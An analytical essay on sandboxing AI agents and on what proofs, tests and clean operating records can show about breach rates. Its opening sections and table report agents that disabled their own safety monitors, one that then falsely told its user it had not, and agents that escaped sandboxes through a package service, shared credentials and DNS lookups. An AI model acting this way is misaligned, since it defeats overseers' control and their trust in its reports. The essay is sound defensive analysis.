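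The newest disclosures concern ordinary coding work inside OpenAI. On October 3, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off automatic alerts to the company's security team while repairing a testing system. Its user had earlier told it not to send messages during a search of Slack, and it took this as a reason to silence the alerts. In a second case, which OpenAI discovered on October 6, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told its user that it had not. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) also reports that OpenAI has seen several other agents start software with monitoring switched off.

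*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (The Pulse of NH, 2026) reports that both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards and interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation for this behavior yet. It is making monitoring harder for models to disable and developing tests for whether they tend to evade it. Whatever the explanation, the agents had permission to edit the systems meant to monitor them, which violates Anderson's requirement that a checker be tamper-proof.

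### What broke in each case

A dash in the table means that the operator or the press reported no failure of that kind.

| Case | Declaration | Authority | Isolation | Egress | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | – | Many workloads shared one credential | Agents took over host machines | Package service relayed their traffic | Run continued after the June 27 alert |
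| OpenAI's long-running model | Two instructions conflicted | Agent could post to GitHub | Flaw in the sandbox | Result became public | Closed quickly, but others had copied it |
| Irregular's tests for Anthropic and OpenAI | Prompt said there was no internet access | – | – | Open by mistake | Some cases went unnoticed for months |
| AISI's hacking exercise | No rules for using the internet | – | – | Open on purpose | Noticed after up to three days |
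| OpenAI's September 20 training run | – | – | – | Name lookups reached an outside service | Took two and a half hours to stop |
| OpenAI's October coding jobs | Agents took routine instructions as permission | Agents could edit their own monitoring | – | – | One agent switched off security alerts |

Egress failed in five of the six cases, and isolation in only two. Even in the Hugging Face case, the agents first reached the internet on July 8, a day before any of them took control of the virtual machine around their sandbox, so breaking out was not what put them online. When one agent that had taken control of its virtual machine tried to connect directly, OpenAI's network controls blocked it, and it went through the package service instead. A stronger virtual machine would probably not have prevented any of the other cases either, except perhaps the GitHub post. For a job like the overnight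 upgrade, the network path and the services at the end of it deserve at least as much scrutiny as the virtual machine.

### Configuration errors or capable agents?

Some of these failures look like ordinary mistakes that a careful administrator would have caught. Irregular's tests had an open connection that nobody had checked, and Claude got into the victims' systems using basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. AISI chose to leave internet access open and later admitted it had not revisited that choice quickly enough as models improved. OpenAI gave many workloads the same credential, kept running unsolvable tasks and did not stop the run on June 27. If mistakes like these are the whole explanation, operators can fix the problem with better checklists and better-trained responders.

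The alternative is that capable, persistent agents find whatever gap exists, so fixing one sends them to the next. OpenAI's experience in July supports this. Its staff repaired the package service on July 5 and 6, but agents found another way out within about a day of the tests resuming, partly by exploiting flaws that the software's developer did not know about. The long-running model and the September 20 incident also support this explanation. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

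AISI gave several models the same kind of test with the same open connection. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. The other five models took none in 44 runs, so an open connection alone did not produce the behaviour. The models can be compared only roughly, because some prompts wrongly led agents to believe the task had no permitted solution, and some agents reused what earlier ones had left online. But AISI also saw unsanctioned actions in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

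Capability alone does not explain this behaviour, however, because newer models did better. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic suspects that changes in training account for some of the improvement, but 30% is still far too high for an operator to rely on the model to avoid such actions.

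Neither explanation fully accounts for the October cases. The agents needed no special skill to remove a monitor they had permission to edit, so the permission was a configuration error. But an ordinary program would never have interpreted a request not to send messages as a reason to switch off security alerts. Many of the configuration errors on this list would have done little or no harm with the software people used to run in such environments.

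I think configuration mainly explains how the agents got out, while capability and persistence mainly explain why they tried. Operators need to act on both. Removing shared credentials and open connections before a run would have prevented Irregular's cases and much of AISI's. But operators can't fix undiscovered flaws, so a boundary that depends on one complicated service remains at risk even when every setting is correct.

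### Why these tests give no failure rate for products

AISI recorded misbehavior in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%, but that is not a general rate for agents, because the test conditions were very different from those of, say, an agent upgrading a library. The testers had told the agents to hack, given them an open connection and switched off the filters that would normally intervene. OpenAI also let some ExploitGym agents reason for far longer than its products allow, and the longer they could work, the more likely they were to join the message board.

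Anthropic's figure of 6 in 141,006 is no better as an estimate of how often a model with an open connection misuses it. The figure measures how often a search found serious harm across many kinds of test, and that search had missed the January incident. A confidence interval would not correct for these problems, because it accounts only for chance variation among comparable runs.

Runs that share a service are not independent. Once one agent at OpenAI had posted working credentials, hundreds of others could use them. Counting each of the 700 attackers as a separate failure would exaggerate how often an isolated agent attacks, but counting the attack as one failure would hide how quickly it spread.

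These tests could also understate some risks in ordinary use. Customers run far more agents than laboratories test, often in weaker sandboxes, and attackers may be trying to hijack the agents. The long-running model and the October agents were doing ordinary technical work, and OpenAI reported no deliberate removal of safeguards in either case. These two cases come closest to showing how products might fail, but OpenAI has not said how many similar jobs ran without incident, so they don't give a failure rate either.

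## What proofs, tests and clean records can establish

A failure rate for agents in ordinary use would depend on how often an agent tries something outside its boundary and on how often the enforcement points let it through. Let a be the probability that a run contains at least one attempt, and f the probability that, in such a run, at least one attempt succeeds. If an attempt counts by where the action leads, whatever the agent had in mind, no breach can occur without one. The breach rate is therefore

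b = a × f

Operators rarely know b. Proofs and tests of the sandbox concern f, tests of the model's behaviour concern a, and only operating records give direct evidence about b.

The value of f depends on the agent as well as the sandbox. An agent that inspects the sandbox, finds the one open route and takes it has a higher f than a program that tries routes at random. A more capable model may make fewer attempts but succeed in a larger share of them, so multiplying one model's a by another model's f doesn't give a valid estimate for either model.

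### What the seL4 proofs cover

A test runs a sandbox in some situations, while a proof covers every situation that its assumptions allow. In the best-known example, the developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, proved that its code behaves as specified, with a computer checking each step. The seL4 project points out that proof, unlike testing, can show the absence of bugs.

In 2009, according to the seL4 project, the proofs linked the specification to the kernel's C code. They now extend to the binary code that the processor runs, so on supported processors nobody has to trust the compiler. A kernel that meets its specification in this sense has no buffer overflows (writes past the end of the memory set aside for them) and is free of several other flaws that attackers commonly exploit.

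NICTA (2013), the Australian research centre behind seL4, also announced a proof of intransitive noninterference for the kernel's 8,830 lines of C. This property means that information can move between parts of the system only along routes that the configuration allows. For example, an operator could let data pass from the agent to a filter and from the filter to the network, but not directly from the agent to the network. A proof can establish such a rule because it covers all possible runs, whereas a monitor cannot enforce it from a single run.

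These results rest on several assumptions, some of which seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out.

- The hardware must work as the proofs describe it. A processor flaw can break the boundary without any error in the kernel.
- The proofs leave out the boot code, the handwritten assembly code, and the code that manages the processor's caches and its table of memory addresses. The developers review these parts by hand.
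- The operator must configure the kernel as the proof requires. The 2013 result required direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device write to memory without going through the processor, to be off. It also ruled out delivering interrupts from devices.
- The information-flow proof covers storage inside the kernel but not timing, so covert channels like Lampson's machine-speed signal remain possible.

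Suppose the billing team ran its virtual machine on seL4. The proofs would cover the kernel's separation of that machine from other programs on the same computer, but not the Linux system inside it, the software that simulates its hardware, the network proxy or the code host. The job also needs a network card, which would normally use DMA, so the team would have to check whether the current proofs apply to its exact configuration.

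Permitted traffic would remain a problem even if every assumption held. The configuration has to allow the agent some route to the model provider, and noninterference doesn't limit what travels along an allowed route. The Cowork upload could therefore have happened on a perfectly verified kernel. For this kind of job, seL4 would greatly strengthen one layer, but a different layer failed most often in 2026.

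### What the Cedar proofs cover

Other proofs concern the component that decides whether to permit a request. Cedar is an open-source policy language from Amazon whose engine returns "allow" or "deny" for each request. A request consists of a principal, an action, a resource and a context, so the rows of the overnight policy would translate quite directly into Cedar.

Cedar's developers wrote a model of the engine in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. They proved that the model denies any request that no policy permits, and that a policy forbidding a request overrides any policy permitting it. Customers run a separate engine written in Rust, and the developers compare its answers with the model's on large numbers of randomly generated requests. The proof covers the model, and the evidence that the Rust engine matches the model comes from testing, whereas seL4's proofs cover the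 binary.

As with the FORGE monitor, the guarantee holds only if the surrounding application sends every request to the engine, describes it accurately and enforces the engine's decision. If a proxy reports the wrong branch name, Cedar can make the correct decision for that branch while the agent changes a different one.

### A conformance test before every run

Neither kind of proof shows that the sandbox for a given run is configured correctly. A conformance test can check part of the configuration. The test is a short, fixed program with no language model. Just before the agent is due to start, a launcher outside the sandbox runs the test with the agent's account, credentials and network path. The test tries one example of each forbidden effect, and if any of them succeeds, the launcher does not start the agent.

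For the overnight upgrade, the program might make the following checks. The team owns every target, so a check that unexpectedly succeeds does no damage.

| Forbidden effect to try | Where the team reads the result | What a success would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Change a dummy file among the project's tests | A comparison of the file before and after | The write policy did not load, or does not cover this tool |
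| Read a dummy file outside the billing folder | The program's output | The sandbox still has broad default read access |
| Contact a website that the policy does not list | The website's log | The network is open |
| Contact the model provider through a second account | That account's usage record | The filter checks the host but not the account |
| Push to a dummy branch | The code host's log | The token is too broad |
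| Reuse the previous night's token | The code host's log | Revocation failed |
| Leave a note in the package store for another sandbox | A second sandbox | Agents can communicate through the store |

The program should also try one example of each permitted effect. Otherwise a sandbox with a broken network connection would pass every network check, because every connection attempt would fail. File tools and shell commands can follow different rules, so the launcher should send some of the checks through the harness, replacing the model's replies with scripted tool calls.

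Such a test is good at finding ordinary mistakes. Irregular's test machines were online although the prompt described them as offline, and one request to an outside website would have exposed that before any model ran. The test would also catch a sandbox that failed to start while the job continued without it. Such mistakes seem common. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search of transcripts from recent internal evaluations. In runs that used the company's sandbox tooling, the search found no model breaking through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find various misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to the compromise of an outside system.

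A fixed program also makes results comparable from night to night, because it makes the same request every time. If the result changes, something in the environment has changed. An agent told to try a forbidden command might decline or choose a different one, and the team could not tell whether the sandbox or the model had produced the result.

The test has gaps because it only works through a list. "Every other host" covers millions of destinations, and the program tries one or a few. It does not search for software flaws or combine permitted steps into a forbidden one. At OpenAI, a check for direct internet access might have passed in July, because agents got out through the package service. The last row of the table would have exposed the agents' message board, but it is easy to include that row after agents have shown it is needed.

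Passing the checks before the run also shows only that the protections worked at that time. The team can repeat the checks afterwards. This would reveal a protection that failed during the night and stayed off, but too late to prevent any breach it allowed.

### Adversarial tests and the strength of the tester

In an adversarial test, a person or a model is free to look for escape routes that a fixed list of checks omits. AISI built SandboxEscapeBench for this purpose and found that advanced models, when told to escape, could often break out of containers that had misconfigurations common in real use. During development, one model escaped by a route that the benchmark's designers had not planned, and that a fixed program based on their list would not have tried.

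A successful escape proves that a flaw exists. How much an unsuccessful test proves depends on the tester. Let π be the probability, before the test, that the sandbox has a flaw the agent could exploit, and d the probability that the tester would find such a flaw if there were one. After a test that finds nothing, the probability that a flaw exists is

π(1 − d) / (1 − πd)

Suppose the team starts with π = 0.5. If the tester would find an exploitable flaw nine times in ten, a clean result reduces the probability of such a flaw from 50% to 9%. If the tester would find it only twice in ten, the probability falls only to 44%.

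The tester should therefore be at least as capable as the agent, because a weaker one may find all the easy flaws and still miss the difficult ones that the agent could use, which are the ones that count in d. The most relevant tester is the model that will do the job, or a stronger one, with its safeguards off, clear instructions to escape, and at least as much time and computing power as the agent will have. The test then needs a second sandbox around the first.

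Even a well-matched tester usually makes far fewer attempts than agents make in operation. If a capable agent has a 5% chance of finding a certain flaw on each try, the chance that ten independent tries all miss it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. About 1,200 agents shared OpenAI's message board. If each made one such try, at least one would almost certainly find the flaw, and it could then tell the others.

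Test results become less informative as models improve. Claude Mythos Preview reached the ceiling of the container-escape benchmark, so that benchmark can no longer measure how much better the next model is. A clean result should therefore be reported with the name of the model that did the testing, the sandbox version, the number of attempts and the time allowed, all of which are needed to estimate d.

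### How often agents exceed their instructions

An adversarial test that tells a model to escape sets *a* to one by design, so it cannot show how often an agent would go too far during normal work. Zhang, Li and colleagues measured something close to that rate in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (October 2026). Their benchmark, AuthorizationBench, tests whether agents keep to what a user asked for when nothing technical stops them from doing more.

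Zhang and colleagues started with 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, and expanded them into 286 tasks in ten areas of life and work. Each task has a contract

A = (I, C, O)

where I is the user's instruction, C the list of results that count as completing it, and O the list of actions that would exceed it. (This A is the benchmark's own notation, not the set of authorised effects defined earlier.) In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. An agent that posts the user's code to the forum from the user's account exceeds its authority even if it then reports the right fix.

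The test environment lets the agent take the actions in O but also leaves a permitted way to finish the task. A simulated user answers the agent's questions but doesn't volunteer where the limits are. After the run, a language model judges separately whether the agent completed the task and whether it did anything in O. A person checked 100 runs without seeing these judgements and agreed with the model in 97 of them about whether the agent did anything in O.

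Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, which covered four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses. Rates for individual combinations ranged from 10.5%, with GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26.6%, with GLM 5.3. The overall rate was almost the same at high reasoning effort (19.1%) as at low (19.3%).

Agents exceeded their authority in 19.1% of completed runs, nearly the same as the overall rate, so completing the task was no sign of good behaviour. Someone who inspects only the finished result could miss all of those cases. In matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures led to more violations than hostile instructions did (23.5% against 17.6%), so many violations would continue even with a defence against prompt injection.

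Asking the user may help agents stay within their authority. Agents exceeded it in 14.0% of runs where they asked a question before finishing, and in 21.6% of the other runs. The agents chose when to ask, so the difference does not show that asking reduced violations. In 68% of the runs with both a question and a violation, the first question came after the first violation. An unattended agent cannot ask anyone, so the 21.6% figure is more relevant to overnight work, though only as a rough guide.

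The benchmark mostly measures harm inside the boundary, because its sandbox permits the actions in *O*. A rate near one in five counts against the claim that the principal authorised everything the agent did. The benchmark doesn't directly estimate *a* for a declared boundary, since many of these actions would count as attempts only if the operator had forbidden them in writing.

The tasks also had a five-minute deadline. Zhang and colleagues did not test longer jobs, which may offer more occasions to exceed the instructions. The judge looked only for the actions in O, so it may have missed other unauthorised actions. On the other hand, Zhang and colleagues built the tasks around known failures, which probably raises the rate above that of ordinary work.

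### Siren: attempts in a weakened sandbox

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Anthropic's test of how agents behave at a sandbox's boundary. The agents do routine tasks in sandboxes that Anthropic deliberately weakened, leaving something useful to the task outside. Anthropic published the results on November 24 and now runs the test on new Claude models before deployment.

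Siren has more than 1,700 scenarios, built from 26 sandboxes. The weaknesses are easy to find, so the test mainly measures whether a model uses them. Some tasks are impossible to finish inside the sandbox. The prompts add urgency or instructions to search thoroughly, but none permits the model to leave. Siren counts three things, according to Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026): whether the model looked at or tried to access something outside, whether it used the bait, and whether it used the bait in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allows, which Anthropic calls misaligned use.

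Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios. Misaligned use was much rarer, at 0.6% to 1.6%. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* gives 12.7% for the older Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5.

The lower figures are encouraging about the models' judgement, but they are the wrong measure for a declared boundary. Such a boundary forbids everything it does not list, so reading a forbidden file is a breach even if the agent does not misuse it. The comparable attempt rate is the 21% to 32% range. Anthropic's figures at the release of Mythos 5.2 fall between the two measures because they count any use of items outside the boundary. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports rates of 3.1% for that model and 39% for Mythos 5 on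 more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping.

Anthropic reduced reaching outside by 68% to 96%, depending on the model, by adding a description of the sandbox and six rules to the system prompt. Among other things, the rules prohibited reading the host's files outside the workspace and using credentials unrelated to the task, and required the model to stop and report when it lacked access that it needed. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement that the rate of reaching outside dropped to about 2% or less for recent models. Mythos 5 still reached outside in nearly a quarter of scenarios with the same rules.

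Anthropic also gave models a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox, which reduced how often they reached outside it by 7 to 33 percentage points. With the written rules, the reporting tool and auto mode combined, misaligned use fell to zero for five models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5. With these measures, two models completed about nine percentage points fewer of the tasks that they could have done inside the sandbox. Anthropic had tuned auto mode on the same episodes, so it may do worse on new ones.

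The billing team should certainly put its declared boundary in the prompt, since a few paragraphs of text cost almost nothing. The effect on b is easy to illustrate. If a is 2% and the sandbox stops the agent in 999 of every 1,000 runs that contain an attempt, then

b = 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.00002

or one breach in 50,000 runs. With a at 32%, the same sandbox would allow about one in 3,100. If the sandbox has an open gap that agents easily find, f is close to one, and even the well-instructed agent breaches its boundary in about one run in 50.

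The 2% figure is unsuitable as the attempt rate for a real job, because Anthropic says that Siren's rates do not estimate how often such behaviour occurs in practice. Anthropic designed the scenarios to tempt models, which pushes the rates up. But in 43% to 67% of scenarios, the recent models mentioned that they might be in a test, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older models. Anthropic cannot tell whether this suspicion makes models more careful. If it does, the attempt rate *a* could be higher in real use, where they have less reason to suspect a test.

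### The rule of three

A company with thousands of runs behind it can try to estimate b from its own records. Suppose that every run has the same probability p of a breach, that runs are independent, and that n runs have passed without one. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

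Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean runs, the upper bound is 3/3,000, or one breach in 1,000 runs. The true rate may be far lower, but the record alone cannot show that. The billing team, with one run a night, would need more than eight years to accumulate 3,000 clean runs.

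To support a claim of at most one breach in a million runs, an operator needs about three million clean runs, 120 times the 25,000 reported for iFood. At iFood's average of four US cents per run, model usage would cost about $120,000, which a large operator could afford. Keeping the model, the tasks and the sandbox the same throughout would be much harder.

When breaches have occurred, the breach rate can be estimated with an interval instead. In AISI's hacking exercise, 10 of 122 runs included unsanctioned actions, which gives an exact 95% interval of about 4% to 15% if the runs were independent. But this figure pools seven models, so an operator choosing one model would learn little from it. For Mythos 5 alone, with 9 of 43 runs, the interval is 10% to 36%. The five models with no such actions had only 44 runs between them, so by the rule of three, their combined rate could still be nearly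 7%.

### Why a clean record proves less than the formula suggests

Repeated runs of the same task often succeed or fail together. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of their tasks three times with every combination of model and harness. The agent finished the task within its authority in 75.7% of individual runs. If runs were independent, all three would have succeeded in about 43% of the sets. The actual figure was 63.6%, because some agents consistently succeeded on certain tasks and failed on others. Repeating a task that suits the agent therefore provides less new information than the same number of independent runs would.

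Failures can also cluster. Willison (2026), in *30th July 2026*, quotes Anthropic's statement that four of the six runs in which Claude broke into real systems affected the same organisation. The six runs therefore do not count as six independent failures.

Statisticians sometimes adjust for such groups by replacing n with an effective number of runs

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of runs in each group and ρ measures how alike their outcomes are, from 0 for independent runs to 1 for identical ones. Siren's scenarios come from 26 sandboxes, or about 65 scenarios per sandbox. For a model with no misaligned use in 1,700 scenarios, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.18%. If ρ were only 0.1, the effective number would be about 230 and the bound about 1.3%. If every scenario in a sandbox had the same outcome, there would be only 26 effective runs, and the bound would exceed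 10%. Nobody has published ρ for Siren, so these figures only show how sensitive the bound is.

A new model makes the old record much less useful. On Siren, misaligned use fell from 25.8% to 12.7% and then to at most 1.6% over three versions of Mythos. A record collected with one version would have been a poor guide to the next, and a later version could be worse. If a vendor replaces its model every three months, a nightly job accumulates about 90 runs with each one, and even a clean record of that length supports an upper bound of only about 3%.

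Changes to the harness or the tasks have a similar effect. On AuthorizationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority in about 14% of runs in two harnesses and 19% in the third. A thousand library upgrades without a violation are little evidence that an agent will stay within its boundary when it starts editing customer records, even with the same model and sandbox.

Some breaches also go unnoticed. If reviewers detect each breach with probability s, a record with no detected breaches supports an upper bound of about

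3 / (ns)

If the checks would notice only half of all breaches (s = 0.5), the bound doubles. Anthropic's first search found three of the four incidents of this kind that it later knew of, which would make s at most about 0.75. BTW Media suggests asking which transcripts and network logs Anthropic had kept, what period those records covered, and what rules it used to search them.

For leaks, s may be close to zero. For example, if an agent reveals a customer's name through its choice of package version, the log shows only permitted downloads. A long record with no detected leaks may therefore mean only that nobody could have detected one. More runs won't fix this, because the bound depends on the product ns.

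Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if the only evidence about a conventional software system is that it has worked without failure for a certain time, it has roughly an even chance of doing so for the same time again. They had in mind systems such as aircraft controls, whose required failure rates are so low that no feasible amount of testing could confirm them.

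A simple calculation gives the same result for agent runs. Suppose that before the first run the operator considers every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. After n clean runs, the probability that the next m are also clean is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

With n = 3,000 clean runs so far and m = 3,000 runs to come, the probability of no breach in the coming runs is almost exactly one half. To be 95% sure of no breach, the operator can forecast only about 158 runs ahead. Good evidence about the design, such as a proof or a strong adversarial test, would justify a more favourable starting assumption and a longer forecast. But the calculation would still assume that the next runs resemble the earlier ones and that somebody would have noticed a failure.

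### Evidence for each strength of the claim

| Evidence | No effect occurs outside the boundary | No information leaves except as permitted | The principal authorised everything the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel proof, as for seL4 | Strong for the kernel, if the hardware, unproved code and configuration meet its assumptions | Strong for storage channels inside the kernel; no support for timing or the content of permitted traffic | No support |
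| Policy-engine proof, as for Cedar | Supports correct decisions, if the application submits every request truthfully and obeys the answer | No support for the content of permitted requests | No support beyond what the policy states |
| Conformance test | Detects listed faults at the time of the test | Detects listed open routes, but not covert channels nobody listed | No support |
| Adversarial test | A success disproves the claim; a failure supports it only as far as the tester matches the agent in skill and effort | Can expose particular leaks, but a failure is weak evidence that none exist | Can expose unwanted actions, but cannot show that none exist |
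| Behavioural test | Estimates a under test conditions, but not f | Misses leaks that look like ordinary work | Estimates how often agents exceed their instructions: 10.5% to 26.6% on AuthorizationBench |
| Clean record of n runs | Bounds b at about 3/n, if runs are independent, conditions stay the same and reviewers detect every breach | Very weak, because leaks may leave no trace | Weak unless somebody compared each run's actions with the request |

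## Putting the evidence into one argument

None of these kinds of evidence supports the operator's claim on its own. An assurance case combines them into a structured argument that a stated claim about a system holds in a stated setting.

### What an assurance case contains

The top claim states what the system achieves, and the setting states where and for what use. The writer divides the top claim into sub-claims small enough to check, gives evidence for each, such as a test result, and explains why the top claim follows if all the sub-claims hold. The writer also lists the doubts that could defeat the case. The evidence may be wrong because a test ran on the wrong configuration, or it may be accurate but not enough to support the claim because the test omitted the route an agent would take.

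When the claim is about safety, engineers call the document a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Writers often present safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation, as a diagram that runs from a top-level goal through sub-goals to the evidence. By 2014, about three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

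AI developers and researchers took up safety cases in 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. AISI planned to sketch cases for models more advanced than any existing at the time, each for a particular training or deployment context. Anthropic published its own sketches and expected that a full case could run to hundreds of pages. It thought a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible, but wanted a clear, checkable argument, ideally with a bound on the probability of catastrophe.

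### The objection from safety engineers

Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York argue that AI developers use the term "safety case" but follow little of the method. In the cases they criticise, developers finish a model, test it, find no dangerous behaviour and conclude that it is safe to deploy. An aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence that it is safe.

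Feakins and colleagues also object to safety cases that attach evidence to a claim with no argument in between, as one published example does for the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". They reject a proposal to turn successful cases into fixed standards, because a safety case should change with its system for as long as the system is in service. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case that merely confirms a decision already made.

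Their alternative starts with hazards, meaning potential sources of harm. The developer first tries to eliminate each hazard. If that is impossible, the developer makes harm less likely or less severe and records the residual risk. A named risk owner then accepts this risk or pays for further work. Under the British principle "as low as reasonably practicable", the owner may stop when the cost of further work would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

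The paper offers an appraisal and a sample diagram, but no evidence that cases built this way prevent more accidents. Its distinction between design and testing still applies well to agents. If agents can write to a package store, they might use it to exchange messages even if none did during a week of testing.

### A case for the overnight upgrade

The billing team could make this top claim:

*When this version of the model upgrades one library in the billing repository under version 12 of the overnight policy, it causes an effect outside that policy in at most one run in 1,000.*

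The setting also includes the versions of the harness and virtual machine, the single run each night, and the fact that no other agents use the package store. The claim does not cover the quality of the upgrade, which a colleague judges before merging it.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The boundary is decidable | Two people separately classify the same 50 effects, including awkward ones; each enforcement point reports the policy it loaded | They disagree about an effect, or a loaded policy differs from version 12 |
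| The agent's authority is no wider than declared | A list of every credential that works from inside the sandbox, with results of trying forbidden actions with each | A credential permits an action that no row of the policy covers |
| Every effect passes an enforcement point | A map of all routes out of the virtual machine; the conformance test; escape attempts by the same model | An outside service records an effect that no enforcement point logged |
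| Outgoing data is bounded | A list of what each recipient can observe; the proxy's limits on package requests | A planted string reaches the registry, or the registry can observe something missing from the list |
| A breach is noticed and stopped in time | Unannounced drills with harmless breaches, timed from start to stop | A drill overruns its limit, or an alert arrives and the run continues |

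The step from these sub-claims to the top claim also needs justification. If the first three hold, an effect outside the policy can occur only when an enforcement point fails. The fourth covers information that leaves in permitted requests. The limit on package requests keeps the information sent to the registry to about 30 bits a night, not counting what request timing could reveal. The team cannot set a useful bound on the information sent to the model provider, so the case has to name the provider as a trusted party.

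The fifth sub-claim limits how long a breach lasts and gives the team a reason to believe its count of breaches. For irreversible effects such as disclosures, the case depends on the other four.

It is worth spending an afternoon deciding in advance how to classify ambiguous effects. For example, if the company's CI server builds the agent's branch as soon as it arrives, one reviewer may count the build as an effect of the run and another may not. They can't determine whether a breach occurred until the policy has a row for this case.

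The tolerated rate determines how much testing the team needs. By the rule of three, a clean record that supports one breach in 1,000 would take more than eight years of nightly runs. But the team can also produce attempts on purpose. Suppose that *a*, the share of runs with an attempt, is 32%, the highest rate for recent Claude models in Anthropic's Siren test. Then *f*, the share of those runs in which an attempt succeeds, can be at most

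0.001 / 0.32 ≈ 0.3%

About 960 clean runs, each containing an attempt, would support that figure. If *a* were only 2%, *f* could be 5%, and 60 clean runs would be enough. These numbers hold only if the runs are independent and the attempts resemble those the model would make unprompted, so repeating one blocked command 960 times would provide almost no evidence.

Evidence for the fifth sub-claim has to cover the response as well as the alert, because a drill that measures only the time to the alert can record a success while the agent is still online. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident through its new monitoring. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, over 30 hours before the break-in. In the real escape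 through name lookups in September, the system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. According to Stan's report, the agent stayed online for two and a half hours. If both accounts count from the same moment, more than two of those hours passed after the review began.

### Why layers cannot simply be multiplied

The overnight job has a filter on the virtual machine's host and could have another in the company's cloud network. Suppose each fails in 1% of runs. Both would fail in 0.01 × 0.01, or one run in 10,000, only if the failures are independent, meaning that one filter's failure makes the other's no more likely.

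Suppose a program generates both filters' rules from one policy file, and a mistake in this file opens both. Let *c* be the probability of such a mistake in a run, and *q* the probability that a filter fails for some reason of its own when the file is correct. Each filter then fails with probability

c + (1 − c)q

and both fail together with probability

c + (1 − c)q²

If the shared file causes a tenth of each filter's failures, *c* is 0.001 and *q* is about 0.009. Both filters then fail in about 0.00108 of runs, or one in 925, which is nearly 11 times the rate for independent filters. A third filter with the same failure rate, reading the same file, would reduce that only to about one in 999. The team would gain far more by having a second person write one set of rules separately.

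The agent can also be a shared cause of failure. If one run in 50 contains a determined search for a way out, and each filter fails in half of those runs and never otherwise, each filter still has a failure rate of 1%. But even if the filters fail independently during such a search, both fail in 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005 of all runs, or one in 200. The figure would be the same if the filters came from different vendors and shared no settings.

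Safeguards that depend on the model's own conduct can also weaken together. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it exceeded its authorised scope more readily than its predecessor and was less honest about which actions it had taken. An operator who relied on the model's restraint and its final report on its work as separate safeguards would have weakened both by upgrading.

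OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the Hugging Face incident showed why the company should not rely on sandboxing alone. OpenAI now combines several kinds of protection so that others can help if one fails. This approach is sound, but a team cannot calculate a failure rate just from the number of layers. It also has to list what the layers share, including administrator passwords, configuration files, software libraries and the people who respond to alerts.

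### When one component fails

A requirement that OpenAI announced in August 2026 avoids the need for such a calculation. OpenAI wants its new network controls to prevent an agent from reaching the internet or other internal networks just by taking over one workload or one of the services behind it. The package service in July would not have met this requirement, because it was a single program with access to both the agents and the internet. OpenAI has also removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, which are rights that an account holds all the time.

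The billing team can apply the requirement on paper by taking each component in turn, assuming that the agent fully controls it, and tracing where the agent could go next.

- From the virtual machine, the agent can reach only the proxy, which still applies its rules.
- A package store that fetches packages on request has its own internet connection, so it fails. A store that a trusted program fills before the run and then disconnects passes.
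- The proxy has to reach outside services. It passes only if separate software on another machine restricts it to the permitted destinations.
- The host passes on the same condition. If both filters run on the host, an agent that escapes the virtual machine and takes over the host could switch them off together.

A second filter outside the host would therefore protect against a failure of either the proxy or the host, unless one stolen administrator password gives access to everything. The team should test passwords and keys the same way it tests components.

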